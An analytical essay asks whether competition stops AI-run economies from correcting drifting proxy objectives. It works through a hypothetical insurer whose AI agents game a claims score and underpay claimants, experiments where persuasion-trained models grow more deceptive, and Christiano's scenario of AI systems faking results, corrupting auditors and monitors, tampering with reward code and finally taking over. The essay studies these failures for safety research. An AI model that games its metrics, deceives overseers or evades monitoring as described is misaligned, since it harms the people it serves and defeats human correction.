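# Does competition stop AI-run economies from correcting the wrong targets?

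## The argument and its terms

Organisations that hand decisions to AI systems have to define success for those systems, and they usually define it by something they can measure, such as profit, clicks or closed cases. A measurable target can diverge from what people wanted it to track. One argument about AI risk holds that this happens to any operator, with or without competitors, and that competition matters only afterwards, because correcting the target costs money that only an operator without rivals could afford to spend. If the argument is right, competition would stop an AI-run economy from correcting its wrong targets.

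### An insurer and its score

Suppose a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders, uses AI agents to settle claims. The agents read the file, make an offer, negotiate and pay. The owners want fair settlements, meaning that each claimant gets what the policy owes. The managers can't measure fairness directly, so they score the agents on the share of claims that close within 30 days without a complaint, and they train each new version of the agents against that score. The insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, on which it owes a total of $400 million under its policies.

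For the first six months, the score and the settlements improve together because the agents answer letters faster and lose fewer documents. After those easy gains run out, training still reinforces whatever raises the score. Although no one instructed them to underpay, the agents begin to make quick, low offers to people who need the money that week, write letters that make the offer sound final, or put the complaints page four clicks deep. Complaints made after day 30 do not count towards the score.

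| Months since launch | Claims closed within 30 days without complaint | Amount paid, as a share of what the policies owe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 95% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |
| 12 | 88% | 90% |
| 18 | 94% | 81% |

The managers see only the middle column. By month 18 the insurer is underpaying its claimants at a rate of $76 million a year.

The score is a *proxy*, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. *Proxy drift* is the widening gap between a proxy and what it stands for. It can come from systems optimising the proxy harder, as here, or from a change in conditions, which the system itself sometimes causes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do, and so change the data behind its later suggestions.

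*Correction* means closing the gap. The insurer could do this by deploying more slowly. If each new version handles a tenth of the claims for three months before it gets the rest, the managers have time to look at late complaints and lawsuits from the trial group. If a new version saves $20 in handling costs per claim, withholding it from the other 22,500 claims for a quarter costs $450,000, or $900,000 a year with two new versions a year.

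Better measurement is another way to correct the target. An outside adjuster could recalculate 2,000 randomly chosen claims a year at $300 apiece, or $600,000 in total, and the agents could be scored on how close they came to the adjuster's figures. That would catch the low offers. But the new score is also a proxy, and agents that train on it for long enough may learn to write files that lead an adjuster to a low figure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that this problem recurs because any approximate definition of a safe or aligned model will almost certainly be open to gaming, and the automated defences against gaming have objectives that can go wrong in the same way, so each attempt to fix a proxy introduces another.

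Or the insurer could bring back human review. If a claims handler checks one offer in four before it goes out, at $40 a check, the checks cost $1 million a year and delay each of those claims by a couple of days. How much this helps depends on how carefully the handlers check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A handler who can approve an offer with one click but must write a memo to change it will probably approve many bad offers.

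The *correction cost* is the money, time or output that an actor gives up to make a correction. The three measures cost $2.5 million a year in total. If they work, the insurer also pays out the missing $76 million in settlements. If there are no other insurers, policyholders pay $76 million more in premiums and get $76 million more in settlements, so as a group they lose only the $2.5 million. If a rival still underpays, the $76 million becomes a difference in price between the two insurers, and customers see the price when they buy but don't see the settlement until after a fire.

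### A wrong objective and a badly learned one

The insurer's agents learned exactly what the score rewarded, but the score was faulty. *Outer misalignment* is a fault of this kind, in the objective that people give an AI system, as opposed to a failure to learn that objective. The terminology goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines the outer alignment problem as the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the objective they specify. The inner alignment problem is a gap between the specified objective and the one that the trained model pursues, if it pursues any. The paper gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the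 doors or for the red objects, because both habits earned the same reward in training. Heading for the red objects would be an inner alignment failure, since there was nothing wrong with the reward.

The insurer could have this problem too. Suppose its managers had somehow defined fairness exactly and rewarded exactly that, but nearly all the training claims came from policyholders with lawyers. The agents might learn to be fair only to people with lawyers. Rewriting the score would not help, but training on a wider range of claims might.

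Maier and colleagues express the failure to learn as a sum. Let L be the specified objective, written as a loss, so that lower is better:

L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error remains because training stops short of the best settings. Estimation error comes from learning on a finite and often biased sample of the world, and approximation error comes from the limits of what a model of a given size can represent. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice all of them are above zero. The sum does not include outer misalignment because that is a fault in L itself, so even if all the errors were zero, the insurer would have agents that are perfect at closing claims quietly.

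Other papers make much the same division in different terms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates "goal misspecification" with a failure of outer alignment and points out that a system can have both faults at once. In the DeepMind paper's example of such a mixture, researchers trained models in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. The two faults are therefore harder to separate in a running system than in theory. The argument about competition concerns outer misalignment and assumes, for the sake of discussion, that the systems learn their objectives well.

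### Rivals and slack

In an *AI-run economy*, AI systems make most decisions on production, trade and investment. The insurer's repair shops, bank and reinsurer would each work to their own scores, and any of those scores could drift.

A *lone actor* is a single operator, or a group acting as one, that no competitor can displace. A state monopoly on insurance would qualify, and so would a whole industry under an agreement that every member keeps. Where there are competitors, the *share shift* is the business that moves between a firm that corrects its target and a rival that does not. If the insurer takes in $600 million a year in premiums, full correction adds about 13% to what it has to charge. That increase might drive away one customer in twenty, or half of them. The argument depends heavily on the size of the share shift, and nothing about AI determines it in advance.

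*Slack* is resources or time that an actor can spend on something other than keeping up, without losing its position. The term comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and is easily confused with waste. An insurer has slack if it can set an adjuster to rereading old files and still keep its customers, whereas an adjuster who sits idle all year is waste. Scott Alexander (2020), in *Studies On Slack*, warns against picturing slack as people ignoring the competition and going to the beach. Slack in his sense can help an actor win because it leaves room for things whose benefits come late, and some systems do best with a moderate amount of competition.

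*Another Look at 'Slack'*, a short version of an article in a philosophy journal, keeps the original definition of slack as an absence of binding constraints on behaviour and examines what "binding" adds. A law against sleeping under bridges constrains rich people too, but it does not bind them, since they have houses. An actor can escape a binding constraint if the constraint goes away, or if the actor has a buffer against it or finds a way around it. More resources therefore do not always mean more slack. For example, spare office space gives no more slack to an insurer whose binding constraint is next year's premium.

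Removing a constraint can even leave an actor with less slack. If a law required insurers to hold every claim for ten days for review, repealing it would give each insurer more freedom. But once one insurer settled claims in two days, the others would have to follow, and none would have time for a second look.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Proxy drift arises whoever runs the systems.
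2. People can notice the drift while they can still correct it.
3. Correction works, but it costs something.
4. A lone actor could pay the correction cost, and would.
5. Rivals cannot pay it without losing their position.

The conclusion is that competition decides whether anyone corrects the drift, and does not decide whether drift occurs.

The argument compares a world with competition to one without it, so it fails if both reach the same result. If nobody notices the low settlements in time, or no remedy works, claimants lose out under a monopoly as much as under competition. The same is true if a monopoly insurer could pay for the correction but would rather spend the money elsewhere. It has less reason to care what its customers think, because they have nowhere else to go. The argument also fails if competing insurers have enough spare money to pay for the correction, or if few customers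 leave, because then insurers make the correction in both worlds. And if drift needed competition to start, competition would cause the fault as well as hinder its correction, which is a simpler and harsher view than the one set out here.

The claim about rivals also depends on how strong the competitive pressure is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that this pressure may leave AI companies with a trade-off between faster releases and investment in reducing risk. A firm facing that trade-off can still choose caution, so the argument holds only if the trade-off is so steep that cautious firms do not survive.

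### Where the ideas come from

The five-premise form is a reconstruction. The parts come from several writers who used them for different purposes.

The account of competition goes back to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). In the pattern the essay keeps returning to, some competitors gain an edge by giving up something that everyone values. The rest must copy them or drop out, and the competitors end up roughly where they started, but without the thing they gave up. The essay also describes a lone actor, a ruler who has no competitors and so could keep what competitors would sacrifice, though Alexander adds that everyone then depends on the ruler's whims. *Studies On Slack* uses evolutionary thought experiments to contrast Mowshowitz's term, "slack", with this kind of total competition, and points out that no individual can decide alone to compete less hard.

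The idea of drift comes from *What failure looks like*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Part I begins by contrasting goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But trial and error over short periods cannot show how well they are helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice. Likewise, it is easier to tell whether reported crimes have fallen than whether crime has, and easier to measure wealth on paper than real control over resources. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the difference, because it can search through huge numbers of strategies for whatever improves the measure.

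The post then gives examples of proxies that stop measuring what they were meant to measure. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until the profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Law enforcement reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, but eventually does this by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators end up undermining people's ability to see the problems that legislation was meant to solve. For a while, people recognise such problems, improve the proxies and add ad-hoc restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, these repairs become too hard for human reasoning and are left to trial and error, which is also guided by an easily measured objective. Christiano expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer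 for a time, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether the situation is good.

In the comments, Christiano described Part I as the case "where our only problem is specifying goals", which is outer misalignment. Part II covers systems that seek influence for its own sake, though he concedes in the post that these can't be cleanly separated from proxies that have broken down completely.

Two commenters asked how much of this is about AI. Tobias Baumann objected that human organisations already optimise for what is easy to measure, and asked why powerful AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely means techniques that try a lot of things and do more of what works, and agreed that a bias towards measurable goals is not a necessary feature of AI. Mowshowitz asked whether the post described a future catastrophe or current events. If it even partly describes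 current events, the record of ordinary markets and institutions is evidence about the argument, not just an analogy for it.

Christiano discusses rivalry only briefly in Part I. He writes that some states may really put on the brakes, but they "will rapidly fall behind economically ...". The post thus gives two reasons why drift would go uncorrected: people stop being able to understand it, and those who stop fall behind their rivals. An actor with no rivals would avoid only the second problem. Christiano returned to the scenario in a longer story in 2021, and debated with the researcher Andrew Critch how much competition contributes to it. Competition is decisive only if, for some time, people still understand what has gone wrong and know roughly how to fix it, but hold back because of their rivals.

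## Whether proxy drift occurs without rivals

The first premise, that proxy drift arises whoever runs the systems, could mean only that drift can start without rivals. It could also mean that rivals make no difference to drift, so a monopoly insurer and one with ten competitors would drift equally far. The argument's conclusion, that competition does not decide whether drift occurs, suggests this stronger reading. The evidence for the weaker reading is good, but rivals may well affect how strongly systems optimize for a proxy, and perhaps which objectives survive.

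### One designer, one robot

The best support for the premise is a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), in which a person who wants to improve the world has to work through a robot. A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person cares about. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with every attribute. Once the robot has used up the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot has a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

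Any state the robot settles on must have every unmentioned attribute at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and score higher, so it would not have settled.

That is sometimes a disaster, and the paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The condition fails if, for example, utility is x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 100. The robot could then move a million units from y to x without making the person worse off.

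Diminishing returns usually rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

or roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The first condition holds if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually falls to zero, provided that utilities and costs simply add up across attributes and marginal costs stay above some positive number.

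The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum value. When both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy it optimises and however it does so. The theorem also shows that if the first condition fails, the robot can optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this result.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers score the system on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero.

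| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works for the first half of this process. By the time the proxy reaches 14, utility is back at its starting level. The last 1% of improvement in the proxy then lowers utility by almost 2 points.

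The floor of zero limits the damage here, but it also makes the starting point matter. A platform that had put everything into advertising, with revenue at 10 and the rest at zero, would gain from the same proxy, going from 10 to 14.1. The second condition, that an unmeasured attribute can fall a long way, excludes such cases.

This model has only one robot and one designer. The harm comes entirely from limited resources and an incomplete list, so drift can occur without rivals, at least in theory.

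*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts to argue that even a careful designer would leave things out. Economists and legal scholars have long known that contracts are incomplete because the parties make mistakes, can't practically think through every case, and can't enforce some terms. The paper concludes that a misspecified reward is a fundamental problem, not just a result of poor engineering. A monopolist faces the same difficulty, and governments with no competitor have also set targets that went wrong.

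A proxy can go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal, as well as by leaving an attribute out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which also has a single optimiser, studies proxies that do this only slightly. In its main example, the final goal gives a large reward M, but an agent that pursues it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward. If the proxy gives M/20 for staying at the intermediate goal, the agent does better on average by staying there permanently. Similarly, an investment fund that rewarded its AI system slightly for holding cash, and generously for what the cash eventually paid for, might find that the system never spent the cash.

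### Updating the proxy in time

The theorem describes where optimisation ends up. In the example, an operator who stopped the robot when the proxy reached 10 would get the best available outcome, but under the model's assumptions the robot keeps going.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add reviews. Every δ units of time, the person checks the state of the world and may keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. A worst-case robot could still ruin an unmentioned attribute between two reviews, however close together, for a tiny gain on a mentioned one. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. So they assume an efficient robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the proxy and never wastes any.

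With an efficient robot, it works for the person to write a new proxy at each review from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, treating the others as fixed at their present values. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in utility. A robot moving slower than ε travels less than εδ between reviews, so utility keeps rising as long as εδ is smaller than the radius of that neighbourhood.

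In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers picked the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 a month, designers who review the system every two months will see the values reach 5 in month 8. Designers who review it every six months will see values of 4 in month 6 and correctly carry on. By their next review, in month 12, the values are 7 and the whole gain has gone. If the system ran three times as fast, reviews every two months would be no better than reviews every six months are now.

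For this strategy to work, the reviewer has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including community well-being, which the paper calls extremely hard to measure. The robot must also leave the person free to change the proxy. The paper's alternative is a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant while it works. Each gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but such a robot is hard to build when nobody has the full list of attributes. In theory, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

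This result counts against the strong reading of the premise, because drift in this model doesn't require rivals. A lone actor can choose both ε and δ. Rivals can still make drift worse if they speed up optimisation. A firm with rivals may release new versions sooner, which raises ε, or skip a review, which raises δ. Two firms with the same faulty proxy and equally able designers could then end up at different rows of the table because one of them rushed.

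### Whether competition also causes drift

Some writers treat competition as a source of proxy drift. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that competitive systems need proxies. To rank firms, hospitals or scientists, someone has to reduce a lot of information to a single scale, and the competitors then try to score well on it. If successful firms grow and others imitate them, practices that serve the proxy also spread among people who never thought about the proxy.

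This explains why markets are full of proxies, but a monopolist needs them too. The insurer in the earlier example used its score to compare versions of its own agents, which didn't involve other insurers.

In the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. A third model, gpt-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 personas, each of whom read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages.

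El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts about the same item, the audience votes, and the model trains on the winning draft and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of the drafts. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

The gains are win rates against the same model before training, in percentage points above 50%. Another model, gpt-4o, checked the messages for harm. The table gives the results for text feedback on the measures closest to lying. In elections and social media, a message counted as "disinformation" if it contained figures that were not in the source.

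| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Unsourced figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Unsourced figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Unsourced figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Unsourced figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

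Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common too, but stayed below 2%. Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after training.

These results are easy to overstate. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is correct for Qwen but is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

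The gains carry over to people, at least in one case. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices. The harms depend more on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personas with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Unsourced figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

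The experiment is weak evidence that competition causes drift. Each training step kept the better of two drafts by the same model about the same product, and the prompts don't mention a competitor. A monopolist could follow much the same procedure by testing two versions of an advertisement on its customers and keeping the one that sold more. Models compete with each other only in the evaluation, where the opponent is usually an earlier version of the same model. The experiment better supports the premise it seems to contradict, that drift can occur without rivals, because the models drifted when they pursued sales and votes without a separate rival in training.

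Rivalry may still contribute to the drift. The simulated shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so one seller could gain a sale only if the other lost it. Votes are also zero-sum. A monopoly insurer has less reason to write persuasive advertising and might not write any, in which case rivalry explains why anyone trains a model to persuade at all. A cleaner test would be to train some models to sell to a shopper who can buy from one seller or walk away, and others to compete with a rival that is also being trained, then compare how much each group lies at the same level of sales.

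*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes a little closer. It put simulated AI sellers under three kinds of economic pressure: higher platform fees, a price war and financial distress. Where reputation was the only check on sellers, they deceived buyers at broadly similar rates under all three. Only the price war is pressure from rivals, so rivalry doesn't look like a special cause of deception here. When the market added what the paper calls warrants, deception fell almost to zero under fee pressure and financial distress, but stayed about as common in the price war as it was without them. This roughly fits the five-premise argument, in which rivalry does more to stop the remedy from working than to cause the fault. However, every seller worked in a market with other sellers, so the study has no lone actor for comparison.

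### When selection changes the objective

The objectives discussed so far were faulty from the start. A more serious challenge to the premise is that competition could turn a sound objective into a faulty one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an early, general version of this idea: AI designs will vary, some will spread faster than others, and competition will favour selfish ones, much as a free market can favour profitable companies that pollute.

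In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model the idea in a market economy where firms own machines that produce output. Each machine's software contains a number h. The machine uses its first h units of output to make copies of itself and the rest to make goods for people. The efficient machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and makes consumer goods with the rest. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine with a slightly higher h.

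If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can keep machines with h above 1 rare. Their price can fall to zero, and firms then have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers can't read the software at all, these mutants get as much electricity as other machines and multiply faster.

The surprising case lies in between. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error between −a and a, and scrap everything that lies outside the normal range. A mutant's growth per generation is then at least

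h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. As h rises above 1, the first factor grows in proportion, while the chance of detection at first grows much more slowly. Take a = 0.1 and errors that cluster around zero in a triangular distribution. A machine that makes 10% too many copies gets caught half the time, and at 1.10 × 0.5 = 0.55 its line dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many gets caught only once in 200 times. Its line grows by a factor of about 1.005 per generation, which makes it roughly 140 times as common after 1,000 generations.

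More precise signals don't help, because some mutations are always small enough to go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studies a related problem in a simulation of a hundred farms, each run by a language model under a short written constitution. Each farm grows either hops or barley and has to trade to make beer. The constitution at first requires the farm to give at least half of its beer to humans, and the farm invests whatever it keeps in expansion. In every round 40 farms die, and each replacement goes to a surviving line with a probability proportional to what that line invested. The new farm gets a copy of that line's constitution. The models also revise their constitutions after each round.

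Over 100 rounds, humans received 13.9% of the beer. When the constitution also told farms to refuse trade with partners who would not commit to sharing at least 40%, humans received 21.6%. A third version also told farms to refuse trade with anyone who lacked such a rule. This raised humans' share to 26.7%, but farms turned down so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer in total. In the last 20 rounds, humans' share was about 6% under all three versions.

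A simplified version of the model shows why strict rules fail in the end. Suppose farms are either selfish or strict, strict farms give away a share s and trade only with each other, and each type occasionally mutates into the other. With N farms and very rare mutations, the long-run share of strict farms is

(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹).

With 11 farms and s = 0.5, that is about 0.1%. Strict farms can withstand a few selfish ones, but once strict farms are in the minority, they have few partners and still give away half their beer. The constitution that lasted longest told farms to share, and to exclude others, only while farms like them made up a large enough majority.

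Part of the decline in Chassang's simulation could happen on a single farm with no rivals, because the models revise their constitutions with productivity in mind and have room for only ten principles. Over these revisions, the duty to humans gradually weakens, becomes conditional or gives way to notes about which seeds grow well. Selection adds to the decline, since farms that share less get more copies. The figures combine the two effects, so they don't show how much of the drift rivals cause. A run in which every farm revised its constitution but none died would help to separate the effects.

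In Ely and Szentes's model, the competition that matters is between machines, and firms play almost no part in it. A single operator with a million machines would see the same mutants spread if it had the same noisy signals and scrapped only the machines that looked abnormal. Having no rivals therefore doesn't protect an operator from competition among the copies it runs. In the model, nobody can modify the software, but an actual operator might have remedies, such as reinstalling all of it from a master copy every month, at some loss of output.

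Selection doesn't always favour selfishness. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the 2023 paper, points out that intelligent people with foresight do much of the selecting, and they may choose docile and obedient systems even in a ruthless market. It accepts that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds that alignment can survive selection if humans specifically reward aligned systems, since benefits that reach every lineage alike give the aligned ones no advantage. These rewards also have less effect as AI systems become able to recover from shocks without human help. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, keeps the AI agent's objective fixed instead of letting it evolve, and finds that market prices can restrain the agent from diverting resources.

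### What "competition decides" can mean

Suppose the rest of the argument is right, so that a lone actor would notice drift and pay to correct it, but rivals could not afford to. The possible outcomes are then as follows.

| | Rivals | Lone actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty objective** | Drift, and nobody corrects it | Drift, then correction |
| **Sound objective** | No drift to correct | No drift to correct |

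Only the top left cell, which has both a faulty objective and rivals, is bad, so removing either one avoids the bad outcome. In the insurer's case, that outcome costs claimants $76 million a year. Without rivals, the insurer would fix the problem for $2.5 million a year, and a sound objective would prevent it entirely. The savings from removing rivals and from correcting the objective add up to almost twice the loss, so no specific share of the $76 million can be attributed to competition.

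"Competition decides" is more defensible if it means that, of the two causes, competition is the one that varies. If *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* is right that objectives are almost always incomplete, nearly every real case belongs in the top row, and the outcome depends on whether there are rivals. If people learned to write sound objectives for half of all systems, the quality of the objective would matter as much as the number of rivals, and someone trying to prevent the bad outcome could reasonably work on either.

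The table also treats its rows and columns as independent, which the selection models give reason to doubt. An economy of rivals that started in the bottom left cell could move to the top left one as less generous objectives spread. If a lone actor also let drift continue, the outcome would depend only on the objective.

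## Whether drift is noticed in time to correct it

An actor with no rivals and plenty of slack may still let drift continue because it doesn't know that anything is wrong. The second premise is that people notice drift while they can still correct it. The insurer's managers probably could have. Their score didn't reflect the low offers, but a lawsuit or a suspicious adjuster could have exposed them, and the managers could then have gone back to last year's agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular reviews also depend on people noticing drift in time.

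Christiano's 2021 story, which he didn't offer as a forecast, describes a society that gradually loses the ability to notice drift in time to correct it. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is harder and society handles AI more competently, but the outcome is worse. The AI systems learn their objectives well, so the fault lies in the objectives, as the argument about competition assumes.

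### From frauds to meaningless warnings

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and investment funds, design robots and other AI systems, and help the US military decide which drones to buy. At first, this all makes sense to people. Then the factory designs become too complicated for anyone to judge how they trade off cost, quality and robustness, so people judge the systems by results. The products sell, account balances rise, and cities stay safe in war games.

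Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city if the enemy corrupts the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

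People fix these problems without much trouble. When a fraud comes to light, they give the adviser a large penalty, however good the account looked beforehand. They train the systems on the corrected audit figures and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn that results must still look good a year later. The second premise holds at this point, and competition does little harm, because an adviser that avoids Ponzi schemes is also a better product.

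Next, people extend the measurements by auditing the auditors, putting cameras in the auditors' offices and backing up each camera with a hundred others. When untraceable drones begin to threaten cities with theft and kidnapping, new rules on surveillance and bookkeeping make someone liable for every attack, and these rules work, although hardly anyone understands how.

The economy keeps getting harder to follow. Most automated factories make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. AI systems also take over designing and maintaining the monitoring, and their only real goal is that nobody ever reports a problem.

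For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the explanation. Eventually people can't tell real warnings from bogus ones. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Investigators who take a factory apart can't tell what the parts are for. In the end, the machines seize the sensors and permanently fill the training data with good news, and humans are dead or powerless.

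One reader asked why no inspection system would earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that people would train systems to do that if they could follow the evidence. The story requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out all the catches. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view.

Other readers doubted that engineers would lose track so completely. One wrote that a car is still a box with wheels and an engine, so an AI system could hardly hide a machine gun in it by accident. Another thought the system would more likely remove some structure that no crash test requires, and people would die in crashes they would have survived in a more conservative design. Engineers could then add a test and have a new prototype within a week. Drift in products like this would stay visible, though some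 people would get hurt first. Christiano worries that people who learn only from outcomes may eliminate near misses without preventing catastrophes.

### Why fewer incidents may mean little

Christiano (2023) explains in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* why it is hard to learn much from a fall in the number of frauds. An AI system rewarded for measured results can corrupt the measurement in many ways. It can flatter the person who rates it, exploit the simple tests the rater runs on its code, write false logs, or tamper with a server so nobody can reconstruct what happened.

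If a system breaks a server and a person gives it a low reward, training may teach it to leave servers alone or to make sure that nobody flags the damage next time. Either habit would have avoided the penalty, and Christiano thinks it's unclear which one training would produce. He also doesn't expect systems to progress gradually from small deceptions to large ones, because people catch and penalise half-measures. But he thinks clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance if the problem is real.

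The insurer could face the same difficulty. Suppose it counts complaints for two years instead of 30 days, and complaints then fall by half. Its agents may be making fairer offers, or they may be making low offers only to people who never complain. An outside adjuster can tell which, but only while adjusters can still work out what the insurer owes under a policy.

### What rivalry adds to the story

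Rivalry matters most in the middle of Christiano's story. By then many people are frightened, and they still understand the economy well enough to shut it down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts investigate. But a state that did either alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can forecast well what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. This is the situation in the five-premise argument, where people can see that something may be wrong and have a remedy, but rivalry keeps them from using it.

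Even in this period, people have reasons besides competition to carry on. They are getting beautiful new homes and great products, and it isn't clear what the harm is as long as things keep going well. A government without rivals would have no better evidence of harm, and its citizens would presumably like the homes just as much.

By the last stage, rivalry hardly matters, because even if every state agreed to a truce, their inspectors still couldn't tell a widget factory from a weapons factory. Nobody has a method for building better sensors. People can use existing sensors to design new ones, but the designs still have to optimise something people can already measure. Real improvements come from people who anticipate a problem and think of something new to look at, and they do this far too slowly.

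Rivalry may also help to explain how people got into this position. When Critch asked what made the systems misaligned, Christiano replied in part that people hadn't replaced them because they knew of no alternative that was "similarly useful". People may still have known of a safer but less useful alternative. Rivals might have had to reject it, while a lone actor could have accepted slower growth. A lone actor would have been as helpless as everyone else only if nobody knew of any safer alternative, even a less useful one.

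### A lone actor with more time

In the story, the world takes about three years to go from somewhat strange to a singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. Christiano himself guessed this would take between 3 and 30 years. He thought the story would be much less frightening at a slower pace, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

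A simple way to express the time limit is

time for the fault to show + time to develop a remedy < time until people can no longer judge the remedy.

The table shows the result for an easier and a harder remedy, assuming that people can follow an automated economy until it has grown to eight times its starting size and that a fault takes a year to show.

| The economy doubles every | People lose track after | Remedy that takes 5 years | Remedy that takes 40 years |
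|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | Too late | Too late |
| 3 years | 9 years | In time | Too late |
| 10 years | 30 years | In time | Too late |

Competition decides the outcome for the five-year remedy if rivals are stuck in the first row and a lone actor can choose another. Slower growth isn't enough for the 40-year remedy. A lone actor would have to stop growth for at least a decade, starting while the economy was still small enough to understand and seemed to be doing well.

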